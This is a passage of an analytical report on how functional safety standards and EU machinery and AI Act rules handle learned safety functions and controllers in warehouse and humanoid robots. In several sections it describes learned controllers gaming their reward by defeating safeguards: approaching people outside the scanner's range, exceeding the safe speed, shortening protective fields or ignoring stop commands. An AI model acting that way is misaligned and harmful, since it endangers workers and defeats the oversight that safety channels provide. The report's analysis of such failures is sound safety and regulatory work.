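Under ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks (devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard), designers should address why someone might defeat an interlock as well as how. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an interlock maker's guide to the previous edition, describes a process in which the designer installs the interlock properly, then considers whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat it. If so, the designer tries to remove the reason, for example by adding a special slow mode for troubleshooting. Measures that make tampering harder, such as coded switches that respond only to a matching part on the guard, become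 necessary only if that fails. Fortress Safety warns that concentrating on making tampering harder just moves the problem elsewhere.

The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has a separate clause on minimising the motivation to defeat safety functions, according to IBF's comparison with the 2016 edition.

### Do the same measures work on a controller?

As worded, ISO 14119 does not cover a learned controller that bypasses a scanner, because it applies to interlocks on guards and defines defeat as a foreseeable action taken "either manually or by using readily available objects", such as tape, coins or a spare key. The standard's order of work can be applied to such a controller more easily than its definition of defeat.

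Removing the incentive to bypass a safeguard is even more important with a controller, and in one respect easier. A safety engineer has to interview operators to work out why they tape over a switch, whereas the developer wrote the controller's reward and can change it, for example so that driving faster than 1.5 m/s no longer directly earns more reward. The equivalent of the troubleshooting mode would be a route that lets the robot work without constantly triggering the scanner. But removing one incentive may create another, as with the earlier example of a controller that avoids penalties for protective stops by approaching people where the scanner does not reach. Changing the reward can therefore support the separate channel but not replace it.

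Measures that make tampering harder work differently against a controller than against a worker. A worker needs time and tools to get past a hidden screw or a coded switch, but such small obstacles may not stop a controller that can try thousands of variations in training. But if the controller has no connection to a scanner's settings, the scanner is much better protected from it than a guard door can be from a worker with a screwdriver.

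Measures aimed at people's attitudes to tampering have no direct counterpart for a controller that learns. Two thirds of the survey's respondents thought that a clear commitment from management helps to prevent tampering, but such a commitment doesn't change what a controller has learned. Management still has influence because it decides how many boxes per hour the robot should deliver.

Respondents most often favoured "intelligent" protective devices (72.4%), such as cameras that can tell people from machines. These would remove much of the motive for tampering because they cause fewer unnecessary stops. Many of these devices would also put a trained model into the safety channel, which its designers had deliberately kept simple.

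### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All these standards assume that a machine without power is safe, or at least safer. The two-legged robot is the exception because it may fall on someone if it loses power. To stop safely, it has to keep its balance, which usually depends on a learned controller.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap". They built a conventional safety channel around a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, which moved small cubes in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell. A light curtain guards the open side. Its signal passes through a safety controller and over a wireless link to a computer on the robot, which commands the balancing software to bring the robot to a standstill. Everything up to the wireless link follows established safety methods. Where a conventional machine would have contactors, the robot has an ordinary computer and the manufacturer's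 balancing software, for which nobody has established a failure rate, so the stop as a whole has no performance level.

An abrupt stop may also knock the robot off balance. If the command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before stopping. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 s for the mechanical stop alone. They put the worst-case total at about 1.1 s, which is consistent with the wireless delay they measured. With the longer delay of 192 ms that their safety settings allow, the total is about 1.27 s.

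ISO 13855 turns this time into a distance. The light curtain must be at least

*S* = *K·T* + *C*

from the hazard, where *K* is the person's approach speed, *T* is the total stopping time and *C* is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. With *K* at 1.6 m/s, *T* at 1.27 s and a curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick (*C* = 0.13 m), the distance is about 2.2 m. That is longer than the shorter side of the cell, and it does not allow for the robot walking towards the curtain.

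In 12 tests, Ding and colleagues interrupted the communication while the robot was moving, and each time it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 s. This is encouraging but proves little about reliability, because a robot with a one-in-five chance of falling in each test would still pass all 12 about 7% of the time.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when such a stop will work. They took thousands of moments from a G1's normal work and simulated a stop from each, using a separate fallback controller designed to bring the robot to a stable stance without a fall or collision. They then trained a neural network to identify the moments from which the stop would fail, so that the robot can stop before it reaches one. In many of the simulated failures, the robot's legs stayed still but its upper body hit something, because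 the fallback controller had no information about the surroundings.

At its most cautious setting, the network recognised 99.4% of the unsafe moments in simulation, but it also raised false alarms at 38% of the safe ones. At a different setting, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments in data from the real robot. Higher floor friction, which makes the robot trip, reduced the share it recognised in simulation from 88.8% to 74.7%.

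Sun and colleagues argue that more than 99% satisfies SIL 2, but this is not convincing. SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands only for safety functions that a machine needs less than once a year. IEC 62061 instead counts dangerous failures per hour. If the robot had one unsafe moment an hour, a network that missed 0.6% of these moments would fail about 6,000 times as often as SIL 2 permits. Ding and two Siemens colleagues co-wrote both this paper and the later one on the fail-passive gap, which states that such a monitor cannot by itself support a certifiable failure rate.

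Another approach is to train the stop function itself. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes Safe-Stop, in which one learned policy brings the robot to a standing stop and two learned estimators predict whether it can still do so. If they predict that it can't, the robot switches to a policy for falling. In simulation, the stop succeeded from 96.4% of nearly 180,000 starting positions and failed from about 6,500. These positions came from outside the training data, so the failure rate in ordinary work could be lower. But success rates of this kind are still far below those of a pair of contactors.

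Even with better balance, a robot that stops upright and needs power to stay there has made a category 2 stop, which the standards do not accept as an emergency stop. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's standstill to a category 1 stop, but it would count as one only if the power were then cut. The robot could instead sit or lie down and then cut its own power. It would be safe in that position without the controller, but would still depend on the controller to get there. Until someone shows that this works reliably, the safest course is to keep people beyond the reach of a fall.

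ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. According to ISO, the draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies to robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover complete applications.

By June 2026, the text was a committee draft, and ISO had opened consultation on it. It still has to become a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and then pass a final vote on the same terms (ISO, 2026). Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company in the working group. That points to publication in mid-2028, about eighteen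 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. The Serbian standards institute's entry for the European version, *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (ISS, 2026), lists it under the Regulation but not as a harmonised standard.

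## Which standards cover safety functions that are themselves learned?

No standard yet both explains how to show that a learned safety function is reliable enough and gives manufacturers who follow it a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. The methods engineers use to assess the reliability of relays and contactors do not apply to trained models. The international documents on the subject are either guidance or drafts, and the European standards are late.

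### Why a trained model has no failure rate of its own

Performance levels rely on the fairly stable failure rates of parts that wear out, such as relays. A person detector that no longer learns does not wear out, and its errors are systematic. It normally gives the same answer to the same image, so if it misses a worker kneeling behind plastic wrap, it will miss that worker every time, and so will every copy in other robots.

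How often such an error endangers someone depends on the site. Suppose a worker in one warehouse kneels behind plastic wrap in a robot's path once a year. The detector then fails dangerously once in 8,760 hours, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is too often even for performance level a. In a warehouse where this happens once every 200 years, the same error causes 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which falls within the range for level d. If the second warehouse starts wrapping its pallets by hand, its rate could rise to that of the first, even though nobody has changed the detector.

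Redundancy also helps less with learned detectors than with hardware, because two copies of one detector miss the same worker, while two contactors in series rarely weld shut at the same time. Two different models help only if they make different mistakes. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the scenes in which one model misses a person also cause the other to miss them, both miss the person once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

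### How long a test would take

A manufacturer can still measure how often a frozen detector fails under defined conditions. If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). As in the earlier calculation of 300,000 encounters, 95% confidence requires testing without a failure until this chance drops to 5%:

*T* = −ln(0.05)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

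Level d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so the test takes about 3 million hours, or about 340 years on one machine. Level e takes ten times as long. If the detector fails once during the test, the level d test takes about 4.7 million hours in total.

A fleet of 1,000 robots could complete 3 million hours in about four months. The hours count only if they represent customers' operating conditions, however, and 1,000 robots in one warehouse mostly encounter the same scenes. If a robot meets a person ten times an hour, the test involves 30 million encounters. Staging them all with dummies is hardly practical, and using real people would expose them to an unproven detector. The manufacturer could instead run the detector in the background while a conventional laser scanner protects people, and examine every case in which only the scanner triggered a stop.

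A detector that keeps learning leaves far less time to test each version. If the 1,000 robots share one update a week, each version runs for 168,000 hours. Even if no failures occur, this shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is level a. If each robot learns separately, each version runs for only 168 hours. Simulation can supply many more hours, but a simulated test of detecting a worker behind plastic is only as informative as the simulation is accurate.

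### International guidance on AI in safety functions

The main international document is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements.

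TR 5469 classifies AI by its role, which it calls the usage level. The examples in the table apply these levels to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A learned detector that orders the stop |
| A2 | Works inside that system but cannot make its decisions | A model that checks the laser scanner for signs of a fault |
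| B1 | Helps to develop the system and can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes part of the safety program |
| B2 | Helps to develop the system but cannot make decisions | A tool that suggests tests for an engineer to review |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A motion controller that keeps triggering the speed limiter |
| D | Is outside the safety function and separated from it well enough not to affect it | Software that predicts next week's orders |

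The classification also depends on how well engineers can check the technology. In class I, they can apply existing functional safety standards, which deal with the reliability of safety functions. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary properties. In class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

A small decision tree whose branches an engineer can check one by one might belong in class I. A person detector that is frozen after training and used in a well-lit aisle might belong in class II if its maker can define the task narrowly enough. A detector that keeps learning without supervision would be hard to place outside class III. The scheme is useful because it rates the AI's role separately from how hard the AI is to check. A class III model may be acceptable at level D, but there is no established way to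 justify one at level A1.

The risk factors in TR 5469 include changes in the environment and problems that arise when a system learns from its environment. TR 5469 does not set conditions under which a safety function may keep learning after sale.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, a type of document that can contain requirements. Its three parts will cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC registered the project for the requirements part in May 2024 and says the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. The scope of the guidance part, given in *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, keeps the three uses in TR 5469 and adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. A related scope published by BSI covers all types of AI technology unless stated otherwise, with details on machine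 learning, so it appears to include models that keep learning. A technical specification is not a harmonised standard, so even the finished document would not give a presumption of conformity.

### Machine learning in the risk assessment

ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report, deals with machine learning in the risk assessment of machinery. It covers learning systems designed to act within specified limits, but not machines designed to act beyond them with unpredictable effects. It also excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors. The warehouse robot's motion controller therefore falls within its scope if something enforces the limits on speed and load, but the learned person detector falls outside it even if it is frozen.

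The technical report supplements ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery, which ISO is revising. IBF Solutions wrote in March 2025 that the draft of the new European edition includes the technical report's content and covers unintended, self-developing AI behaviour in its part on risk assessment. This would further weaken any argument that a manufacturer only has to assess the evolution it intended.

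However, the revision's treatment of guards is disputed. At the April 2026 meeting of the Machinery Expert Group, France argued that the draft was incompatible with the Regulation because it would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocking guards were impractical, according to the European Commission's draft minutes. Participants broadly agreed that the draft needed to be improved and aligned with the Regulation. The outcome could also affect learned safety functions, since a camera with a trained model is one possible alternative to a physical guard.

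### Arguing the case instead of measuring a rate

If a manufacturer cannot establish a failure rate, it can set out its reasons for believing that the machine is safe enough. An assurance case does this as a structured argument, in which evidence supports each claim. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it stops before hitting anyone in the aisles of a particular warehouse. That depends on several narrower claims:

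- The detector recognises people in the postures and lighting that occur there.
- It recognises them early enough for the robot's stopping distance.
- Someone will notice if conditions in the warehouse change.

The manufacturer then attaches evidence to each claim, such as test results or records of the training data. If the training and test images include no kneeling workers, the evidence for the claim about postures is clearly incomplete. Adler and Klaes recommend assurance cases as a basis for auditing AI systems. Assurance cases can also cover a model that keeps learning, for example if the manufacturer limits what each update may change and requires someone to re-examine the affected claims before the update takes effect.

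Critics object that people who set out to argue that a machine is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this point in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and argued that engineers should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe. The best-known example is a British Nimrod military aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that its long service record meant it was safe.

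An independent reviewer who is paid to find gaps can reduce this bias. The harder problem is that nobody can list every scene a learned detector will face, so even an argument made in good faith may omit the scene that matters. An assurance case also gives no presumption of conformity, so a notified body or market surveillance authority has to judge the argument on its merits, and two of them may reach different conclusions.

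### Which machinery standards will count in January 2027

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only under the law for which the Commission has cited it. More than 800 standards have this status under the old Machinery Directive, according to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, but the list will lapse with the Directive. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) repeals the list from 20 January 2027. It also added the 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218 to the list, along with new editions of the standards on interlocks and on where to place protective devices. Those citations date from 7 September 2026, so they will last less than five months.

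The Commission intends to cite most of the old standards again under the Regulation. In April 2026, about 670 were under review to see whether they covered the Regulation's new and amended requirements. Where they do not, the Commission will restrict the presumption of conformity, and it gave AI safety as an example. At a meeting that month, some participants wanted to speed up the work by adopting the most restrictive option whenever the standards bodies and the Commission's consultants disagreed. On 21 October, IBF Solutions reported that the Commission was still preparing its first citation decision under the Regulation and expected to publish it before the end of the year.

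In October, the Commission also gave the Expert Group an example of possible restrictions, using the standard for two-roll mills, which process rubber and plastics between rotating rollers. The possible restrictions concerned protection against corruption, control systems and moving parts. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains the requirements on control systems, including the ban on hazardous changes during learning. If robot standards receive a similar restriction, a manufacturer that follows them will itself still have to show that its learned controller complies with the ban.

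Manufacturers of products in Part B of Annex I, such as laser scanners, cannot self-assess if the standard they use is restricted for even one relevant requirement, unless another suitable standard covers that requirement.

### The missing standards on learned safety functions

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for machinery, for standards that deal directly with learning. Its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for standards on self-evolving machinery and on safety functions that depend on self-evolving machine learning. The request separately mentions such safety functions in robots. According to IBF Solutions, the two bodies missed the deadline for some of the priority standards. A second phase, for follow-up work, runs until 2034.

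The request also limits what these standards may contain. They may not define legally relevant terms that the Regulation leaves undefined, so they probably cannot settle whether a frozen model has "self-evolving behaviour". They also may not make conformity depend on a company's management system or the competence of its staff. The second restriction suits a guard or a brake better than a trained model. An engineer can inspect a brake without knowing how the company is organised, but much of the evidence about a model's quality lies in how the company collected data and decided which version to release. A standard could still specify the test itself, for example which postures and lighting conditions the test images must include.

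If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can write common specifications. Under the Machinery Regulation, as consolidated in May 2026, a missed deadline is one ground for doing so. The Commission can use this power only if it has also cited no standard that covers the relevant requirements and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. Any dispute would probably be about what counts as a reasonable period.

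### EN 50742 and changes from inside the machine

EN 50742, on protection against corruption, is the standard closest to completion. Its publication was planned for October 2026, but at the beginning of that month the national standards bodies still had the final draft for a formal vote, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*.

EN 50742 covers section 1.1.9 of Annex III and only two points of section 1.2.1, those on resistance to outside influences and the log of interventions. CENELEC notes in its description of the draft that the standard does not cover the safety of control systems. It therefore does not cover the ban on hazardous changes during learning.

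The manufacturer identifies the software, data and interfaces on which safety depends. It then analyses who could interfere with them and how easily, and gives each safety function a security level from 0 to 3. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks. A warehouse robot with no outside connection might therefore receive level 0, even though its own learned controller could overwrite the scanner's protective field.

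Some of the standard's measures would help against the controller anyway. The standard requires secure authentication for access to safety-relevant settings, such as speed limits, so a controller without the credentials could not change them. The machine must also go into a safe state if it detects an irregularity in its safety data.

These measures are harder to apply to a detector that is supposed to keep learning. If the manufacturer protects the detector's parameters with a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the data, the detector's first update would look like tampering. The manufacturer could leave the parameters out of the check, but they would then be unprotected. Or it could approve and sign each update before the robot uses it. That seems the better choice, although the model would stay fixed between updates, which gives up some of the benefit of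 continuous learning.

The logging rules have a similar limit. If a machine stores its log in a binary format, the manufacturer must document the format well enough for outsiders to write a program that reads the log. A list of a million changed parameters could satisfy this rule without revealing that the detector had become less likely to stop the machine for people.

### AI Act standards as a stopgap

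Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, added by the 2026 amendment, temporarily lets manufacturers rely on standards written for the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system in a machine complies with the relevant standards or common specifications under the AI Act, the law presumes that it meets the requirements of Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". The rule stops applying once the Commission has cited machinery standards, or adopted common specifications, for such systems. It is unclear whether a standard for one type of machine would end the rule for all the others.

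It is also unclear which requirements the presumption covers. Annex III does not yet contain requirements specific to high-risk AI systems, and those the Commission must add may not apply until August 2028. On a narrow reading, the presumption covers only those future requirements and has little effect until then. On a broad reading, it already covers the existing requirements, including the ban on hazardous changes, whenever the machine contains a high-risk AI system.

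The narrow reading is more convincing. The new requirements must reflect those of the AI Act, so standards written for the AI Act should fit them reasonably well. But those standards were not written to show that a robot can stop, and Article 20(10) refers only to "relevant" standards.

For now, the stopgap offers very little on either reading. CEN and CENELEC write the AI Act's standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in development, but the published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first published standard to support the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory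 purposes* (2026) lists 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard.

The standards that would be more useful for a learned stop function are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, both went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard has a listed publication date of 12 January 2027. After publication, the Commission reviews each standard against the AI Act before deciding whether to cite it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to address the transparency of the organisations that develop the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

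A robot maker can therefore use EN 18286 to organise how it develops, tests and documents its person detector, but the standard is not specific to any sector and does not set a miss rate for detecting people. It also does not allow the maker of a Part B product to self-assess, because that requires standards specific to the product category. EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard available under the stopgap, but it is a management system standard, and the Commission has told the writers of machinery standards not to make conformity depend on a management system.

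## What remains of the AI Act for machinery after the 2026 amendment?

Very little of the AI Act still applies directly to a learned safety function in a machine. The Act's main requirements are due to be added to Annex III to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, and there they will bind manufacturers. There is no obvious way to restore the duties that the Act would have placed on model suppliers and employers.

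### From two laws to one

Annex I to the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as lifts and toys, alongside the product's own law. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only through the product's own law.

Machinery was originally in Section A. The maker of a person detector trained with machine learning would have had to show under the Machinery Regulation that the detector stops the robot when it should. Under the AI Act, the maker would also have had to show, for example, that the training images represented the people and places the detector would encounter.

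Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer of a Section A product follows the assessment procedure in the product law. The AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate one. The manufacturer can also combine the risk management and quality management that the two laws require.

On 6 May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to amend the Act, according to Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing. The change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a news item from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery to Section B on 27 July 2026.

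### The articles that still apply

Article 2(2) of the amended Act lists what still applies to high-risk AI in Section B products.

| Article | Subject | Effect for a robot maker |
|---|---|---|
| 6(1) | Which AI in products is high-risk | Decides which systems the future machinery requirements will cover |
| 60a | Testing in real conditions before sale | Allows such tests if a Member State adopts a framework for them |
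| 102 to 110 | Changes to other EU laws | Almost none |
| 111 | AI systems already on the market | Almost none, since few duties remain |
| 112 | Reviews of the Act by the Commission | None directly |
| 57 to 59 | Regulatory sandboxes, which are test programmes under an authority's supervision | Apply only once machinery law contains the AI requirements |

Article 2(2) does not mention the Act's definitions or Articles 6(1a) to 6(1c), which qualify Article 6(1). A court would almost certainly still read Article 6(1) together with these provisions, because nobody can apply it without knowing what a "safety component" is, and Article 6(1a) refers expressly to "paragraph 1 of this Article".

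Read literally, Article 2(2) also removes the permission in Article 4a for high-risk AI in machinery. Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI use sensitive personal data, such as health data, to find and correct bias when other data would not be enough. A robot maker might need such data to check whether its detector recognises wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot. The Commission could hardly restore this permission through a safety requirement.

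The restriction covers only AI that is high-risk because of its role in a product. If the warehouse company uses a separate AI system to rate how fast each employee works, that system is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses. The Act's full requirements apply to it from 2 December 2027.

### Developers of general-purpose models

The amendment does not change the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The main rules on them are in Articles 51 to 55 of the Act, and Article 2(2) restricts the Act only for AI systems, not for models.

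Some developers now base robot controllers on general-purpose models that process images and spoken instructions. Under Article 53, the developer of such a model must provide documentation on its capabilities and limitations to companies that build it into their systems. This documentation may help a robot maker with its risk assessment, but it is unlikely to show how the model responds to a stop signal when the robot is carrying a heavy load at 1.5 m/s. A controller trained only to drive a warehouse robot is not a general-purpose model, so its developer does not have this duty.

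The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises many AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, but not systems related to products in Annex I. National authorities therefore supervise the robot even if one company developed both the model and the robot's software.

### What the Commission has to write

Under the amended Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. These must reflect "the relevant requirements" in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, along with Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. They must also ensure a level of protection consistent with the Act.

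The words "reflect" and "relevant" leave the Commission considerable discretion. The wording is still stronger than that for civil aviation, which is also in Section B. For aviation, the same amendment only requires the Commission to take the Section 2 requirements into account in its rules, and sets no deadline.

Parliament and the Council cannot amend a delegated act, but each can block it within two months, and either can extend that period by two months. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send them the act by the start of April 2028. Even then, manufacturers would have almost no time to adapt.

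If the delegated act is late, or if Parliament blocks it as too weak, the AI Act's requirements do not come back into force for machinery, because Article 2(2) does not depend on the delegated acts. Blocking the act would therefore leave machinery without the new requirements until the Commission produced another.

The Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. But Ståhl and Romani (2026), who represent the trade union confederation ETUC, write in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that it has launched a proposal.

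### The requirements that bear on stopping

Article 9 of the AI Act requires risk management throughout a system's life. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and must take account of what it learns after sale. The maker of a learned detector would have to decide what miss rate is acceptable before seeing the test results. If robots in use drove faster than expected, the maker would have to reassess the risk. Annex III to the Machinery Regulation already requires a thorough risk assessment, but not predefined test thresholds.

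Article 14 requires human oversight. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the AI system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement covers the AI system, not the machine. If someone halts the software that drives a robot, the motors may keep following its last command until another device brakes them. The Commission will have to make clear that the robot must stop moving too. For a two-legged robot, the Commission will also have to reconcile this with the robot's need for running software to stay upright.

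A stop button adds little to the emergency stop that machinery law already requires. Article 14 may be more useful where it requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations, notice unusual behaviour and avoid trusting automation too much. An overseer who can do these things is more likely to recognise a pattern of late stops.

Article 15, on robustness, requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The detector that learns from its release button fits this provision almost perfectly if "biased" covers systematic errors as well as discrimination, because the detector's own stops prompt the button presses it learns from. A motion controller that learns to drive faster because doing so delivers more boxes fits less well, because its outputs are not biased in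 any ordinary sense.

Copying Article 15 into machinery law could weaken the ban on hazardous changes during learning in section 1.2.1 of Annex III. Article 15's wording, "as far as possible", accepts that some risk may remain. A manufacturer could argue that this newer, more specific rule replaces the ban for high-risk AI. The Commission can prevent this by stating that the new requirement applies in addition to the ban.

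Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout the system's life. This may be the most valuable requirement for a controller that keeps learning. A manufacturer that compares data from a thousand robots is much more likely than a customer who tests one robot each morning to notice that a detector has become less reliable.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to a person's health, and serious harm to property or the environment, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Near misses do not count, so a scanner field that was too short could cause many of them without triggering a report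 under this article. However, the Machinery Regulation separately requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about machines that present a risk.

Articles 17 and 19 concern the company more than the machine. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate, where they control them, normally for at least six months. Article 17 requires a quality management system covering testing, data management and changes to the product. The Article 17 requirement will be awkward for the Commission to transfer, because it has told the writers of machinery standards not to make conformity depend on a company's management system. The Commission will have to relax that instruction or accept that no machinery standard can fully cover the new requirement.

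### Suppliers, employers and planned learning

The Commission's list leaves out Article 25 on suppliers, Article 26 on deployers and Article 43(4) on planned changes. Annex III can bind only manufacturers, because it sets requirements for products and manufacturers have to meet them. The Commission's power to add "health and safety requirements" does not extend to creating duties for other companies. The annex can still cover more than a machine's design, since the legislators want it to include incident reports and quality management.

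If the robot maker builds its person detector around another company's vision model, it needs to know which postures and lighting conditions the training images covered. Article 25(4) would have required the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier would provide.

Under Article 25(2), when a company becomes responsible for an AI system by changing it, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. The 2026 amendment spelled out this duty and introduced fines for breaching it, but it also excluded machinery from the duty.

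Annex III could require the robot maker to have this information, which would put indirect pressure on suppliers to provide it. A large manufacturer can refuse to buy a model without this information, but a small integrator that depends on one large developer may get only what the developer chooses to disclose.

Article 26 requires deployers, such as the warehouse company, to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use.

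Annex III can require the manufacturer to include advice on all this in the instructions, but it cannot require the employer to follow it. National worker-protection law may fill some of the gap. The manufacturer's own monitoring under Article 72 is also weaker, because it relies partly on data from deployers and the warehouse company has no duty to report problems. The manufacturer therefore has to secure the data by contract or build a data connection into the robot.

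Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification, and needs no new assessment, if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the original assessment. The Commission can transfer the duty to document planned changes to the Machinery Regulation, because the AI Act's documentation requirements are in Section 2. The exemption from a new assessment is harder to transfer, because the Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" in its main text and these delegated acts may change only Annex III. Leaving the exemption out may make little difference, since that definition already excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

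### When is a motion controller a safety component?

The delegated acts will cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Such a system must be a safety component of a product, or a product itself, and the product must require third-party conformity assessment.

Under the amended Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers them. Unlike the Machinery Regulation's definition, this one also covers components that the maker does not sell separately. A person detector that triggers a stop clearly qualifies by its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives nearly the same example.

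Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of, among other things, "performance optimisation" and "automation", but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. The developer of a motion controller that poses this risk therefore cannot rely on the exclusion, even though delivering more boxes per hour seems to count as both performance optimisation and automation.

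If the manufacturer sized the scanner field for 1.5 m/s, then 2.0 m/s is the wrong speed for that robot, and a controller that drives at it has arguably failed, even if the developer replies that it is doing what its training rewarded. The European Commission's draft guidelines count incorrect outputs and drift as possible failures. They also treat a system as endangering people if it "prevents a protective response", as a controller does when it shortens the scanner's field or ignores a stop command.

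Whether an AI system is a safety component also depends on the rest of the robot. The draft guidelines treat AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if the appliance's design allows a malfunction to cause an explosion or a carbon monoxide leak, even though the AI's purpose is to save energy. By the same reasoning, a robot's motion controller is probably not a safety component if an independent channel limits the robot's speed and cuts the power regardless of the controller's commands. If the manufacturer leaves out the speed limiter, the same controller becomes a safety component.

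The guidelines date from May 2026, before the final amendment, and are still a draft. Their account of purpose closely matches the amendment's recitals. Their account of failure is slightly broader than Article 6(1b), because it covers failures that "could" endanger people, while the article covers only those that "would".

Ståhl and Romani worry that narrowing the definition further could exclude AI that supports braking. Under the current wording, an automatic emergency brake on a forklift qualifies because its purpose is to prevent a collision. The manufacturer would gain little by marketing the brake as driver assistance, since Article 6(1a) excludes only "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance.

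### A dangerous controller that is not high-risk

Article 6(1) classes a safety component as high-risk only if third-party assessment is also required. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats every product in Annex I to the Machinery Regulation as meeting this condition, including those in Part B, which manufacturers may assess themselves if they follow suitable standards. Under the amendment's recitals, too, a product's classification does not depend on which assessment procedure the manufacturer chooses.

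The table applies both conditions to the warehouse robot.

| Part of the robot | Safety component under the AI Act? | Third-party condition met? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector sold separately, frozen or still learning | Yes | Yes, under Part A or Part B | Yes |
| Built-in person detector that keeps learning | Yes | Yes, under Part A | Yes |
| Built-in frozen person detector | Yes | Only if "self-evolving" includes frozen models | Disputed |
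| Motion controller with an independent scanner and speed limiter | Probably not | No | No |
| Motion controller without a speed limiter | Yes | Only if it is self-evolving and keeping to a safe speed counts as a safety function | Uncertain |
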